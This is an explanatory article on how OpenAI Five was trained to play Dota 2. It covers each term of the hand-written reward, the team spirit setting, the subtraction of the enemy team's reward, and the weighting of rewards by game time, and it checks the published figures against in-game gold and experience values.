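# The reward function and team spirit parameter of OpenAI Five in Dota 2

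## Dota 2 and how OpenAI Five learned to play it

OpenAI Five was a system of five neural networks that played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base. The AI company OpenAI trained it from June 2018 to April 2019 on games against itself. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, becoming the first AI system to defeat the world champions at an esport. Its designers wanted it to win games, but they trained it on a hand-written reward, a running score that also rose when a hero gained gold, killed an enemy or brought down a tower. A setting called team spirit set how much of that score each hero kept and how much the team pooled. Early in training each hero kept most of what it earned, and by the end the five shared everything equally.

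### The game

Dota 2, which Valve released in 2013, takes place on a square map with the two teams' bases in opposite corners. Each base contains a large building called the ancient, and a team wins by destroying the enemy's. A team can lead in kills and wealth and still lose, because neither counts towards the result.

Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities. Three paths called lanes connect the bases. Groups of weak computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, march along the lanes throughout the game and attack any enemy in their way. Towers guard each lane in tiers, numbered from the outermost (tier 1) to those beside the ancient (tier 4). The barracks stand behind the third tier. Destroying an enemy barracks gives a team stronger creeps in that lane for the rest of the game, and destroying all of them gives the team even stronger "mega creeps".

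Heroes start weak and grow stronger by collecting experience and gold. Experience raises a hero's level and improves its abilities, and gold buys items. Heroes earn gold by killing creeps and enemy heroes and by destroying buildings, and they also receive a small steady income. Only the hero that lands the killing blow on a creep, called the last hit, gets the gold for it. A hero can also deny a creep on its own side by landing the killing blow itself, which reduces the experience the enemy gets from that creep. A hero that dies loses some gold and stays out of play for a while before returning at its base. Using an ability uses up mana, a reserve that refills slowly.

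Players cannot give gold to a teammate, so two heroes in the same lane compete for the same last hits. Human teams decide who has priority by role. Core heroes start fragile but become very strong with gold and levels, so they usually get first claim on both. Support heroes need less of each, and they protect and heal the cores and set up kills for them. Good support players therefore give up gold they could easily take, a behavior that training tends to discourage if it rewards each hero for its own gold.

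Roshan, the most powerful neutral monster, also matters for the reward. The team that kills it gets the Aegis, an item that revives its holder once.

OpenAI Five played a reduced version of Dota 2, with 17 of the game's 117 heroes and without the few items that let a player control several units at once.

### One network, five heroes

The game runs at 30 frames per second, and OpenAI Five chose an action on every fourth frame, or 7.5 times a second. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), the project's main technical account, puts this at about 20,000 decisions in a 45-minute game, compared with roughly 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go. At each decision, the network received some 16,000 numbers describing what a human team could know about the game at that moment, such as positions, health, items and the time to the next wave of creeps.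 It then chose from 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions, depending on the hero.

OpenAI Five's policy, the rule that turns a history of observations into a probability for each action, was a recurrent neural network with about 159 million parameters. The network carried a memory from step to step. Five copies with the same parameters controlled the five heroes. Teammates in Dota 2 share their vision of the map, so the copies received nearly identical observations. Each copy also received an input identifying its hero and kept its own memory.

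In a post on 25 June 2018, OpenAI (2018) described the heroes' networks in that month's version as having no explicit communication channel. For the final network, Berner and colleagues later added a step that pooled a quarter of the processed observations across the five copies, so that each could use details that only another copy received, such as the terrain near another hero or that hero's previous action. The pooling came before the memory, so a copy could not pass on anything it had stored, and the heroes had to learn to coordinate through training.

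Hand-written rules took some decisions away from the policy altogether:

- which items a hero bought, and in what order
- which of its items it kept ready for use
- the order in which it improved its abilities
- the movements of the courier, a unit that carries purchases from the shop to the heroes

Most of these scripts remained for historical reasons, because the team had started with a small set of learned actions and widened it over time. Buyback, which lets a player pay gold to revive a dead hero at once, was scripted until December 2018, when the policy took it over. A separate search program chose the heroes before a match, using the network's estimate of its chance of winning with each line-up. Not every habit of play can therefore be traced back to the reward, since OpenAI Five learned how to earn gold, for example, but a script decided what to buy with it.

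### Learning from self-play

The networks began with random parameters and improved through self-play. The current version played against itself in 80% of training games and against past versions in the other 20%. OpenAI included past versions to prevent what it called strategy collapse, in which an agent learns to beat its most recent self and forgets how to play against other opponents. Each past version had a score that fell whenever the current version beat it, so the current version faced harder opponents more often. OpenAI used records of human play only to vary the scripted item purchases during training, based on statistics about what people buy.

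OpenAI reported that in the first games of the June 2018 version, heroes walked aimlessly around the map. After several hours of training, they had begun to collect gold from creeps and fight over the middle lane, and after several days they followed basic human strategies. In its announcement after the match against OG, OpenAI said the final system had trained on about 45,000 years of Dota.

What turned all that play into skill was the reward, a number, positive or negative, that each hero received at each step. Training searched for the policy with the highest expected total of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor γ, a number just below 1, sets how much less:

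total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one decision later, and so on. Since γ is hard to read when the steps are so short, Berner and colleagues restated it as a horizon, the span of game time over which future rewards count:

H = T / (1 − γ)

where T is the game time between decisions, 0.133 seconds. A reward that lies one full horizon ahead counts for about 37% of its face value. OpenAI had earlier used half-lives, which come out shorter for the same γ: the June 2018 version went from a half-life of 46 seconds to one of five minutes, or from a horizon of roughly 67 seconds to one of about 440.

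During the long training run that produced OpenAI Five, the horizon rose from 60 to 840 seconds. This raised the weight given to the reward for a tower falling ten minutes later from less than a twenty-thousandth of its full value to about half. In the first seconds of a 45-minute game, the reward for the final victory has about 4% of its full weight with the 840-second horizon and practically none with the 60-second one. For much of a game, an agent with a short horizon therefore learns almost entirely from other rewards.

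Longer horizons helped once the agent was skilled. Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training with several horizons. Longer horizons produced agents that beat the original more often, up to the longest values tried (6 to 12 minutes), though the gains shrank as the horizon grew. So the method could learn from consequences many minutes away. The experiment doesn't show whether an agent early in training could have done the same.

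OpenAI Five learned through Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that OpenAI ran at an unusually large scale. Besides choosing actions, the network estimated the discounted reward that a hero would still collect from the current situation. This estimate is called the value function. PPO compares it with what happened after an action, and makes the action more probable in similar situations if the result was better than expected and less probable if it was worse. To keep the changes small, PPO uses a training objective that stops improving once an action's probability has shifted by about 20% from its value when the game was played. The updated network then played new games to supply more data. The machines running the games sent data for training in pieces of 256 decisions, about 34 seconds of play, without waiting for a game to finish, and the value function was used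 to estimate the reward that would come after each piece.

This procedure makes an action more probable when something good follows it, whether or not the action contributed. Over enough games these coincidences average out, but this takes longer when there are more actions between cause and effect. Working out which action, by which hero, caused a later reward is called the credit assignment problem. If the only reward came from the final result, a team would make about 100,000 decisions in a game (20,000 for each of five heroes) and learn only whether it had won or lost.

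The main advantage of rewarding heroes for things like gold is that the reward comes immediately after the last hit that earned it. This makes it easier to match a reward to the moment it was earned, but not to the hero who earned it, because five heroes act at once. If one hero makes a kill and all five receive the reward, the other four become more likely to repeat whatever they were doing at the time. The team spirit parameter is meant to address this second difficulty.

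OpenAI tracked progress with TrueSkill, a rating computed from wins and losses against a fixed pool of reference agents. Random play is rated 0, and an agent rated about 8.3 points above another wins roughly 80% of their games. A hand-scripted agent that could beat beginners but not experienced amateurs was rated around 105, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat OG was rated 254. All the ratings come from games on the final version of Dota 2, which puts older agents at a disadvantage, so some of the rise over the ten months reflects familiarity with the newer game.

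### From one-on-one to the world champions

OpenAI's first success in Dota 2 was a bot that played the much simpler one-on-one game and beat the professional player Dendi in August 2017 at The International, the annual world championship. OpenAI then moved to the full game with a team of five. The June 2018 version won all its games against teams of OpenAI staff, audience members and Valve employees, under heavily restricted rules. The training run that became OpenAI Five started on 30 June.

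| Date | Opponent | Games won–lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Five top players, four with professional experience | 2–1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret (private) | 1–2 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming and a team of Chinese veterans, at The International | 0–2 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium (private) | 3–0 |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports (private) | 4–0 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance (private) | 3–0 |
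| 13 April 2019 | OG | 2–0 |

OpenAI Five's one defeat on 5 August came after the audience deliberately picked a bad set of heroes for it. OpenAI (2018) reported the next day that the network's predicted chance of winning was 2.9% before play began. The two defeats at The International came in ordinary games that ran long, at 52 and 46 minutes.

OpenAI attributed the turnaround between those defeats and the win over OG to eight times more training compute. The final version won 99.9% of its games against the version that played at The International. Other things also changed in those months. The team modified the network or the game more than twenty times during the run, carrying over the learned parameters each time (a practice it called surgery), and adjusted training settings as it went. The match record alone therefore cannot show how much the reward design contributed.

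From 18 to 21 April 2019, anyone could play against OpenAI Five online in an event called Arena. It won 99.4% of 7,257 competitive games. Its 42 losses were to 29 of the 3,193 teams that played. The wins include 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, in some cases right after the heroes were chosen. Without those games, its record is 4,075 wins in 4,117 games, or 99.0%. GamesBeat reported a total of 42,729 games, which includes cooperative matches.

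On 18 May 2019, OpenAI began training a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final code and no surgery. Rerun took two months and about a fifth of the compute used for OpenAI Five, and it won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. OpenAI stopped training it at that point, with the horizon at 360 seconds. Only four important settings, including team spirit, changed while Rerun trained, so its history is much easier to interpret than that of the ten-month run.

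## What the reward paid for, term by term

In training, each hero's reward at each step was the sum of many small bonuses and penalties for changes since the previous step, such as gold gained, health lost or damage to a tower. Berner and colleagues list 21 kinds of event, each with a weight. OpenAI's developers chose them by hand at the start of the project, drawing on their familiarity with Dota 2. They made minor tweaks when new versions of the game came out, but found that their first choice of what to reward worked fairly well.

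It is hard to reconstruct how often the team changed the reward weights, or when, because the published log of changes to OpenAI Five covers only the major ones. Berner and colleagues count improvements to the weights among the minor changes they left out. They also say that experiments of this size cost too much for them to investigate every detail, so many choices rested on history or preliminary trials. The weights therefore reflect the judgement of people who knew the game well, and the team reports no systematic search for better ones.

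| Group | Event | Weight | Paid to | Unit or condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Gold gained | 0.006 | Solo | Per unit of gold |
| | Gold spent | 0.0006 | Solo | Per unit spent on items without the courier |
| | Experience gained | 0.002 | Solo | Per unit of experience |
| | Last hit | −0.16 | Solo | On top of the gold and experience |
| | Deny | 0.15 | Solo | |
| Fighting | Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | Solo | On top of the gold and experience |
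| | Mana changed | 0.75 | Solo | Fraction of the hero's maximum |
| Survival | Health changed | 2 | Solo | Fraction of the hero's maximum, on a curve |
| | Hero's death | −1 | Solo | |
| | Courier's death | −2 | Team | |
| Objectives | Winning the game | 5 | Team | |
| | Damage to the ancient | 5 | Team | Fraction of its maximum health |
| | Tier 1 tower | 2.25 | Team | Two-thirds as health falls, one-third at destruction |
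| | Tier 2 tower | 3 | Team | Same split |
| | Tier 3 tower | 4.5 | Team | Same split |
| | Tier 4 tower | 2.25 | Team | Same split |
| | Shrine | 2.25 | Team | Same split |
| | Barracks | 6 | Team | Same split |
| | Mega creeps unlocked | 4 | Team | |
| | Aegis gained | 5 | Team | |
| Training rule | Being in the wrong lane | −0.15 | Solo | Per second |

Solo rewards went only to the hero that earned them, while Team rewards went in full to all five heroes. Destroying a tier 1 tower gave each hero 2.25, or 11.25 in total. A hero that gained 375 gold received 2.25, but its teammates received nothing. Team spirit moved reward between teammates without changing the team's total. At full team spirit, the tower was still worth 2.25 to each hero, and the gold was worth 0.45 to each.

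The training system divided rewards by a running estimate of their standard deviation, so the weights mattered mainly in proportion to one another. They can be compared in gold, with one point of reward equal to about 167 gold. A hero's death carried a one-point penalty, and the Win term was worth about 833 gold to each hero.

Rewards for single events are easiest to compare at the start of a game, before a hero shares any reward with its teammates. Game-time weighting shrank every reward except the one for winning as the game went on. The zero-sum subtraction also counted one team's gains as the other's losses.

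### Gold and experience

The reward counted gold when a hero gained it and did not subtract it when the hero spent it. If it had followed the hero's current balance instead, buying a 2,000-gold item would have reduced the hero's reward by 12 points, more than the 10 points each hero received for a complete victory. Training would then have discouraged purchases, even though gold helps a hero only when spent. Scripts chose the items, but the policy could choose to make a purchase near a shop, so the penalty could have changed its behavior.

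Heroes earned a small reward for buying items without using the courier. Each gold spent this way earned a tenth as much as each gold gained, so a 2,000-gold item brought in 1.2 points. Berner and colleagues don't explain this term, but it gave a hero with money a slight reason to shop in person.

The reward didn't subtract the gold a hero lost by dying. Each death had a fixed penalty of 1 point, however much gold the hero lost.

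Heroes also earned reward from their steady income, which was 85 gold a minute before version 7.27 of the game came out in 2020, according to Gamepedia, a wiki for players. Every hero would have received about half a point of reward a minute for doing nothing. This probably did little harm, because the value function could learn to expect the income whatever the hero did, and both teams received the same amount, so the zero-sum subtraction cancelled it.

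A unit of experience was worth a third as much as a unit of gold, and the reward had no separate term for gaining a level. A hero needed 720 experience to go from level 6 to level 7, according to Valve's notes for version 7.21, *Product Update* (2019). Collecting that much earned 1.44 points, spread over the creeps and kills that supplied it.

### Last hits and denies

Every Dota player tries to get last hits, and the reward function encouraged them overall despite giving them a negative weight. A last hit also brings in gold and experience, which were rewarded separately. Berner and colleagues say that this made the reward for a last hit very high, and that the deduction of 0.16 brought the total down to about 0.4.

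Creep values from around the time of the match against OG, which used version 7.21, make it possible to check that figure. Esports Tales' *Dota 2 7.20 update* reports that a deny paid 20% of a creep's bounty, or 7 to 8 gold for a melee creep and 9 to 11 for a ranged one. The full bounties were therefore about 35 to 40 and 45 to 55 gold. Version 7.21 then cut the average for melee creeps by 3. For experience, the best available figures come from an undated guide to a later version by Blix.gg, an esports site: 57 for a melee creep and 90 for a ranged one, alongside bounties of 35 and 50 gold. For a hero that gets all the experience, these values give:

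melee creep: 35 × 0.006 + 57 × 0.002 − 0.16 = 0.21 + 0.11 − 0.16 ≈ 0.16

ranged creep: 50 × 0.006 + 90 × 0.002 − 0.16 = 0.30 + 0.18 − 0.16 = 0.32

A last hit on a basic melee or ranged creep doesn't come to 0.4. Without the deduction, the totals would be 0.32 and 0.48. With it, only more valuable creeps reach 0.4. In version 7.21, the bounty for a ranged creep rose by 6 gold with each upgrade, so after two upgrades a last hit on one was worth about 0.39, if the experience stayed the same. Imprecise source values can't explain the shortfall on melee creeps, because one would have had to give about 175 experience to reach 0.4, three times the figure from Blix.gg.

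The incentive to land the blow was even weaker than these totals suggest. When a creep dies, nearby enemy heroes gain experience no matter who killed it, so a hero that only stood near a dying melee creep would still have earned 0.11. Landing the blow added 0.21 for the gold and subtracted 0.16, a net gain of about 0.05, or the equivalent of 8 gold. For a ranged creep the net gain was 0.14.

A deny was worth 0.15 plus the value of a fifth of the creep's bounty, or about 0.19 for a melee creep. On these figures, a hero earned slightly more reward by killing one of its own melee creeps than by killing an enemy one. In the later version that Blix.gg describes, a deny also cut the experience an enemy hero received from a melee creep from 57 to 15, a loss of 0.08 points, and nobody on the enemy team could take the gold. Esports Tales notes that before version 7.20, a deny gave the hero 25% of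 the creep's experience instead of any gold. That experience was worth about 0.03 for a melee creep, so the change hardly affected the total reward.

### Kills, deaths and health

Killing an enemy hero had a weight of −0.6 because, as with the last hit, the gold and experience it brought were already worth a lot. The net reward depended on the victim. From version 7.20, according to Esports Tales, a kill gave 40 experience plus 14% of the victim's own experience, divided by the number of killers. Just before version 7.27, according to Gamepedia, the killing blow gave 99 gold plus 7.2 for each of the victim's levels.

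Suppose that a hero acting alone kills a level 10 opponent that has collected 5,500 experience. It gains 171 gold and 810 experience:

171 × 0.006 + 810 × 0.002 − 0.6 = 1.03 + 1.62 − 0.60 = 2.05

The gold formula may have been slightly different in April 2019, but this makes little difference. Bo3.gg, another esports site, gives a higher formula for a later version, 125 gold plus 8 per level, which makes the kill worth 2.25.

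Killing a level 1 hero with no experience gave 106 gold and 40 experience, worth 0.72 together, which the fixed deduction of 0.6 reduced to 0.12. The deduction removed more than four-fifths of the reward for the weakest victims but less than a quarter of the reward for the level 10 hero. The first kill of a game earned more because Dota 2 adds a bonus for it, which is 135 gold, or 0.81 points, in the version that Bo3.gg describes.

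The deduction applied only to the hero that landed the killing blow. If two heroes had killed the level 10 opponent together, each would have earned 0.81 for its half of the experience. The killer would also have earned 1.03 for the gold and lost 0.6, while its partner would have earned some reward for the assist gold and lost nothing, so the negative weight narrowed the gap in reward between them.

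The victim lost points in two ways. It paid the death penalty of 1, and it lost its health. For health, the reward used a curve instead of a straight proportion. If x is the fraction of health a hero has left, its health score is

(x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴) / 2

and the reward was twice the change in this score. The formula is the average of two simpler ones. The first is x itself, which falls in a straight line as the hero takes damage. The second, 1 − (1 − x)⁴, falls slowly while health is high and steeply when it is low. A hero at full health has a score of 1, and a dead hero has a score of 0. At half health the score is

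(0.5 + 1 − 0.5⁴) / 2 = (1.5 − 0.0625) / 2 ≈ 0.72

so falling from full to half health cost 2 × 0.28, or about 0.56 points, and falling from half health to death cost about 1.44. Divided into quarters, the losses were:

| Health falls from | Points lost |
|---|---|
| 100% to 75% | 0.25 |
| 75% to 50% | 0.31 |
| 50% to 25% | 0.50 |
| 25% to 0 | 0.93 |

Losing one percentage point of health reduced a hero's reward by about 0.01 when the hero was nearly unhurt and about 0.05 when it was nearly dead. Regaining that health added the same amount, so a potion earned the most for a hero in danger. The reward for healing went to the hero that recovered, so a support that healed a teammate got nothing from this term unless the team shared its rewards. Berner and colleagues say they set this function once and never tuned it.

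A hero killed from full health lost 3 points, 2 for health and 1 for dying. A hero already down to 10% health lost 1.44 from the final blow. Some of this loss may have been temporary. An earlier version of the reward, which the team published in 2018, defined each reward as the increase in a score from one step to the next. If the 2019 version worked the same way and made no exception for revival, a hero that returned at full health regained the 2 points for health. In that case, the lasting loss was 1 point plus whatever the hero would have earned while it was out of play.

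The reward for mana was linear. Casting an ability that used a fifth of a hero's mana reduced the reward by 0.15, which the hero regained as its mana refilled. Attacking with an ability that used a lot of mana therefore began with a small penalty, which the reward for a kill or a damaged tower could easily outweigh.

The penalty for losing the courier was 2 points for each hero, or 10 for the team, compared with 3 for a hero killed from full health. Heroes couldn't steer their own courier, but they could attack the enemy's. OpenAI Five trained in games with several couriers per side until 18 August 2018, when the developers switched to one.

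### Buildings, the Aegis and victory

Heroes earned two-thirds of the reward for a building in proportion to the damage it took, and the rest when it fell. For a tier 1 tower, each hero could earn 1.5 points for damage and 0.75 for its destruction. Esports Tales gives the health of such a tower as 1,800 in version 7.20, so every 100 points of damage earned each hero about 0.08 points. If a team brought the tower down to a tenth of its health and then retreated, each hero had earned 1.35 of the 2.25 points and could still earn the other 0.90 if the team finished the tower later.

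The gradual part of the building reward helped with credit assignment, and the lump sum gave heroes a reason to finish destroying the building. The reward depended on the building's state, so it presumably didn't matter who did the damage. In the first game against OG, two of OpenAI Five's heroes attacked the bottom tier 1 tower until the human players chased them off, and creeps destroyed it half a minute later. In a training game, all five heroes would have received the final 0.75 at that moment, wherever they were.

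Dota 2 also pays gold for towers. Before version 7.27, according to Gamepedia, the hero that landed the last hit received 180 gold, which added 1.08 to its reward. Teammates also receive some gold, and every 100 gold a teammate received would have added 0.6 to that hero's reward.

The tower weights rose towards the enemy base, from 2.25 for a tier 1 tower to 4.5 for a tier 3 tower, then dropped to 2.25 for the tier 4 towers. Shrines, buildings that restore the health and mana of nearby heroes, also had a weight of 2.25. Barracks had the highest weight, at 6 each. Every lane has two of them, one for melee creeps and one for ranged creeps, so clearing a lane's barracks earned each hero 12 points. Destroying the last of the enemy's barracks added 4 more for unlocking mega creeps.

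A victory gave a reward of 10, half from the Win term and half from reducing the ancient's health from full to zero. At the start of a game, the barracks in one lane were worth more than winning. Later, winning could become worth more, because game-time weighting reduced the reward for barracks but not the Win term.

The Aegis gave every hero 5 points, the same as the Win term, for a team total of 25. Reviving its holder could save far less, since a death took at most 3 points from one hero. A team could also earn this reward several times in a game, because Roshan comes back after each defeat. Berner and colleagues don't explain the size of the weight. Presumably the designers were thinking of what a team can do while one of its heroes can die and revive, such as attacking the enemy base.

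A large reward for the Aegis was useless while heroes had no chance of killing Roshan to get it. Version 7.15 raised his health at the start of a game from 5,500 to 6,000, according to Valve's *Product Update*. Early in training the heroes were too weak to beat him, and by the time they were strong enough, they would already have learned to stay away. OpenAI therefore randomized his health in each training game, from zero to the full value, so that even weak heroes could sometimes kill him and learn the value of the Aegis.

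| Event | Reward for the hero that acted | Total for its team |
|---|---|---|
| Last hit on a melee creep | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Last hit on a ranged creep | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Killing a level 10 hero alone | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| Dying from full health | −3 | −3 |
| Destroying a tier 1 tower, with the last hit | 3.33 | 12.33 |
| Gaining the Aegis | 5 | 25 |
| Destroying both barracks in a lane | 12 | 60 |
| Winning, including damage to the ancient | 10 | 50 |

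A victory was worth 24 solo kills of level 10 heroes, or about 300 last hits on melee creeps, to the team, and about five kills or 60 last hits to a hero that kept everything it earned. The table leaves out the gold for barracks and Roshan, and the gold teammates receive for a tower.

### How the 2018 version differed

The reward the team published in 2018 was mostly the same, with identical weights for gold, experience, health, mana, kills, deaths and mega creeps. The team said then that its own Dota experts had designed the weights at the start and changed them only a handful of times, which fits the later account.

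The building weights look different but agree once multiplied out. In 2018, each hero had a score for every one of its own team's buildings that was still standing:

score = w × (1 + 2h)

where w is the building's weight and h is the fraction of its health that remained. A tier 1 tower had a weight of 0.75. At full health it contributed 0.75 × 3 = 2.25, and just before it fell it contributed 0.75. The defenders therefore lost 1.5 points as its health ran down and 0.75 when it fell, the same split as in 2019. The zero-sum subtraction gave the attackers what the defenders lost. The other towers, the shrines and the barracks match in the same way, with 2018 weights of exactly a third of the later ones.

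Winning was worth a total of 10 in both versions. In 2018 the ancient had a weight of 2.5, so damage to it was worth 5 and its destruction another 2.5, and a separate bonus for winning added the final 2.5. By 2019 the developers listed the last two rewards as a single Win term of 5.

Other terms did change, or appear in only one version:

| Term | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Last hit | +0.16 | −0.16 |
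| Deny | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Aegis gained | None | 5 |
| Courier's death | None | −2 |
| Gold spent without the courier | None | 0.0006 per unit |
| Being in the wrong lane | −0.02 | −0.15 per second |

The two lane penalties may be the same. The 2018 figure had no unit, but if it applied to every decision, it would equal exactly 0.15 per second at 7.5 decisions a second.

The Aegis is the largest difference between the 2018 and 2019 rewards. In 2018, taking it earned a team no direct reward, so a hero had to learn its value from the later fights it helped win, whereas in 2019 the reward was immediate.

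The sign of the last-hit weight is harder to interpret. In 2018 the team described the 0.16 as a supplement to the gold and experience, and in 2019 Berner and colleagues described it as a reduction, so each sign agrees with its own explanation. They don't mention that it changed. With the same creep values as before, the two versions give quite different prices:

| | With +0.16 (2018) | With −0.16 (2019) |
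|---|---|---|
| Melee creep, whole reward | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Melee creep, gain from landing the blow | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Ranged creep, whole reward | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Ranged creep, gain from landing the blow | 0.46 | 0.14 |

Neither version gives 0.4 for an ordinary creep of either kind, so that figure doesn't show which sign the training code used. The sign matters most for melee creeps, where a last hit earned about seven times as much reward with the positive weight as with the negative one. Explaining how eagerly OpenAI Five's heroes went after last hits would require knowing which weight was used, and for how much of the ten months of training.

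## Adjustments for the enemy team and for game time

In addition to weighting rewards during training, OpenAI's system subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward and reduced most rewards as the game went on. Both adjustments applied in the same way to all five heroes on a team, so they were separate from team spirit.

### Subtracting the enemy's rewards

Only one team can win a game of Dota 2, so anything that helps one team hurts the other. Raw rewards don't follow this rule. If a hero on each side kills a creep at the same moment, both earn reward, although neither team has moved closer to winning. Berner and colleagues corrected for this by taking the average of the five enemies' rewards away from each hero's own:

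adjusted reward = ρ − (average ρ of the five enemies)

Here ρ is a hero's raw reward. Call the two teams' average raw rewards A and B. With five heroes on each side, the adjusted totals are

first team: 5A − 5B

second team: 5B − 5A

These add up to zero, whatever happened in the game.

Because of the subtraction, a single kill changes the reward of all ten heroes. Suppose a hero acting alone kills a level 10 opponent that started the fight at full health. The killer earns 2.05 points of raw reward, an average gain of 0.41 per hero on its team. The victim loses 3 points, an average loss of 0.60 per hero on the other team.

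| Hero | Raw reward | Enemy average | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killer | 2.05 | −0.60 | 2.65 |
| Each of the killer's four teammates | 0 | −0.60 | 0.60 |
| Victim | −3 | 0.41 | −3.41 |
| Each of the victim's four teammates | 0 | 0.41 | −0.41 |

The killer's teammates each gained 0.60 points wherever they were on the map, so a hero's reward depended partly on what others did even when team spirit was zero.

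The subtraction also created rewards that are not in the list of weights. For example, the list has no reward for killing the enemy's courier, but each enemy lost 2 points when the courier died, so each hero on the other team gained 2.

### Why peaceful farming stopped paying

In its June 2018 post, OpenAI said the subtraction was meant to keep the agents from finding "positive-sum situations", where both teams earn reward together. An obvious example would be a truce in which both teams collect gold without attacking each other.

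Suppose all ten heroes avoid one another and each takes three melee creeps a minute. Together with the steady income, that earns each hero about 1 point of raw reward a minute. After discounting, a constant stream of reward is worth its rate multiplied by the horizon. With OpenAI Five's final horizon of 840 seconds, or 14 minutes, an endless truce would be worth 14 points to every hero on both teams. Winning pays 10 and ends the game, and with it all further income. On these figures, a team that could destroy the enemy's ancient right away would earn more by leaving it alone. (Game-time weighting would lower the value of the truce, and the growth of heroes' earnings over a game would raise it.)

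With the subtraction, each hero in the truce earns 1 − 1 = 0 points a minute, while winning still earns a reward. The truce also becomes unstable. If one hero starts earning 2 points a minute, its team's average rises to 1.2 and each enemy loses 0.2 points a minute, which gives the enemy team a reason to attack. But the subtraction cancels only what both teams earn equally, so a team that farms faster than its opponents still collects the difference for as long as the game lasts.

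Self-play makes this kind of truce a more serious risk. The same network usually controlled both teams, so a habit of leaving the enemy alone would have appeared on both sides, with no aggressive opponent to punish it.

Agents have found such arrangements in Pong, a video game like table tennis. In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), two agents learned to play it under different rewards for scoring a point. When scoring earned a positive reward, the agents sometimes chose to put the ball back into play. When it earned nothing or a penalty, they learned to avoid relaunching the ball, and larger penalties led them to keep a ball in play for longer. Because Pong is much simpler than Dota 2 and the experimenters lowered the reward on purpose to see the agents cooperate, the result makes OpenAI's worry plausible but does not show that OpenAI Five would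 have stopped fighting. Berner and colleagues report no training run without the subtraction, so its effect on play is unknown.

The reward design in *Hokoff* (2024), a dataset for training agents on the similar game Honor of Kings, also subtracts the enemy's reward from a hero's own so that the total is zero.

### How the subtraction rewarded defense

OpenAI's second reason for the subtraction, also given in 2018, was that it rewarded defense automatically. The weights include a reward for destroying a tower but none for saving one. Because the attackers' gain is subtracted from the defenders' reward, defenders who save a tower avoid that loss.

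When attackers have reduced a tier 1 tower to a tenth of its health, 0.90 of its 2.25 points are still at stake. Each defender loses those 0.90 points if the tower falls, but keeps them if the team drives the attackers away and the tower survives.

The defenders receive no reward at the moment they save the tower, so they learn from the rescue through the value function. Suppose the value function's estimate includes a two-thirds chance that the tower will fall, which is an expected loss of 0.60 points for each defender. If the attackers retreat for good, that expected loss disappears, so the result is 0.60 points better than predicted and PPO makes the defenders' recent actions more probable.

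This works at full strength only for Team rewards. When an enemy earns a Solo reward, its team's average rises by only a fifth of the amount. Keeping an enemy hero away from a melee creep deprives that enemy of about 0.16 points, but raises the reward of each opposing hero by only 0.03. The separate reward for a deny is 0.15, about five times as large, and without sharing it goes entirely to the hero that lands the blow. The automatic incentive to hinder the enemy is therefore weak in small contests over creeps.

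### Why the subtraction did not affect rivalry between teammates

Subtracting the enemy team's average reward changed the rewards of all five heroes on a team by the same amount. If one hero has earned 3 points, a teammate has earned 1 and the enemies have averaged 0.5, the adjusted rewards are 2.5 and 0.5, still 2 points apart. Two heroes in the same lane therefore had just as much reason to compete for a last hit as they would without the subtraction.

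Team spirit did not affect the size of the enemy average that was subtracted, because sharing rewards within a team leaves the team's average unchanged. Subtracting before sharing also gives the same result as subtracting afterwards.

The subtraction probably made learning noisier, however, because a hero's reward now also depended on five enemies, most of whom it could not influence at any given moment. The value function could learn to predict the enemies' steady earnings, but not every kill in a distant lane. These unpredicted kills added noise, which OpenAI averaged out over batches of one to three million time steps.

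### Shrinking rewards over the course of a game

Berner and colleagues point out that a hero that struggles to kill one weak creep at the start of a game can often kill many with one hit by the end. The late game therefore produces far more reward, both positive and negative, and training on the unadjusted amounts would have focused on late play and neglected the opening. OpenAI had noted in 2018 that the late game also takes up more of the playing time, and that a bad start can be hard to recover from.

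To even this out, the system multiplied rewards by a factor that fell with game time:

factor = 0.6^(T / 10 minutes)

where T is the time since the game began. The factor drops by about 5% every minute and halves roughly every 13.6 minutes. For a tier 1 tower, worth 2.25 points to each hero before the adjustment, it gives:

| Game time | Factor | Reward for a tier 1 tower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 1 | 2.25 |
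| 10 minutes | 0.60 | 1.35 |
| 20 minutes | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| 30 minutes | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| 45 minutes | 0.10 | 0.23 |

The factor applies equally to all ten heroes at any moment, so their rewards still add up to zero.

If a hero's earnings grew by two-thirds every ten minutes, the factor would cancel the growth exactly. A hero that earned 1 point a minute at the start and 4.6 points a minute half an hour later would receive about 1 point a minute at both times. Berner and colleagues don't say how fast rewards grew or how they chose 0.6. They also don't report a training run without the weighting, so they don't show how much it improved the opening.

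The factor corrects for gold and kills coming more easily later in the game. Because it depends only on the clock, it also cuts the reward for destroying a tower, which a team can do only once per tower. A tier 1 tower earns each attacker 1.35 points if it falls at minute 10 and 0.81 at minute 20. This gave a team a reason to take towers early, in addition to the ordinary discount on future rewards.

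The two effects can be combined into a single horizon. On its own, game-time weighting acts like a horizon of about 19.6 minutes, or 1,175 seconds. Combined with the discount at OpenAI Five's final setting, this gives

1 / (1/840 + 1/1175) ≈ 490 seconds

At any point in the game, the time weighting therefore made future towers, kills and gold count as if the horizon were 490 seconds instead of 840. Early in training, when the horizon was 60 seconds, the weighting shortened it only to about 57.

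### Exempting the reward for winning

Berner and colleagues say that the factor applied to every reward except the one for winning or losing. In the team's 2018 description, the factor multiplies all rewards. OpenAI may have added the exemption later, or the 2018 description may have left it out.

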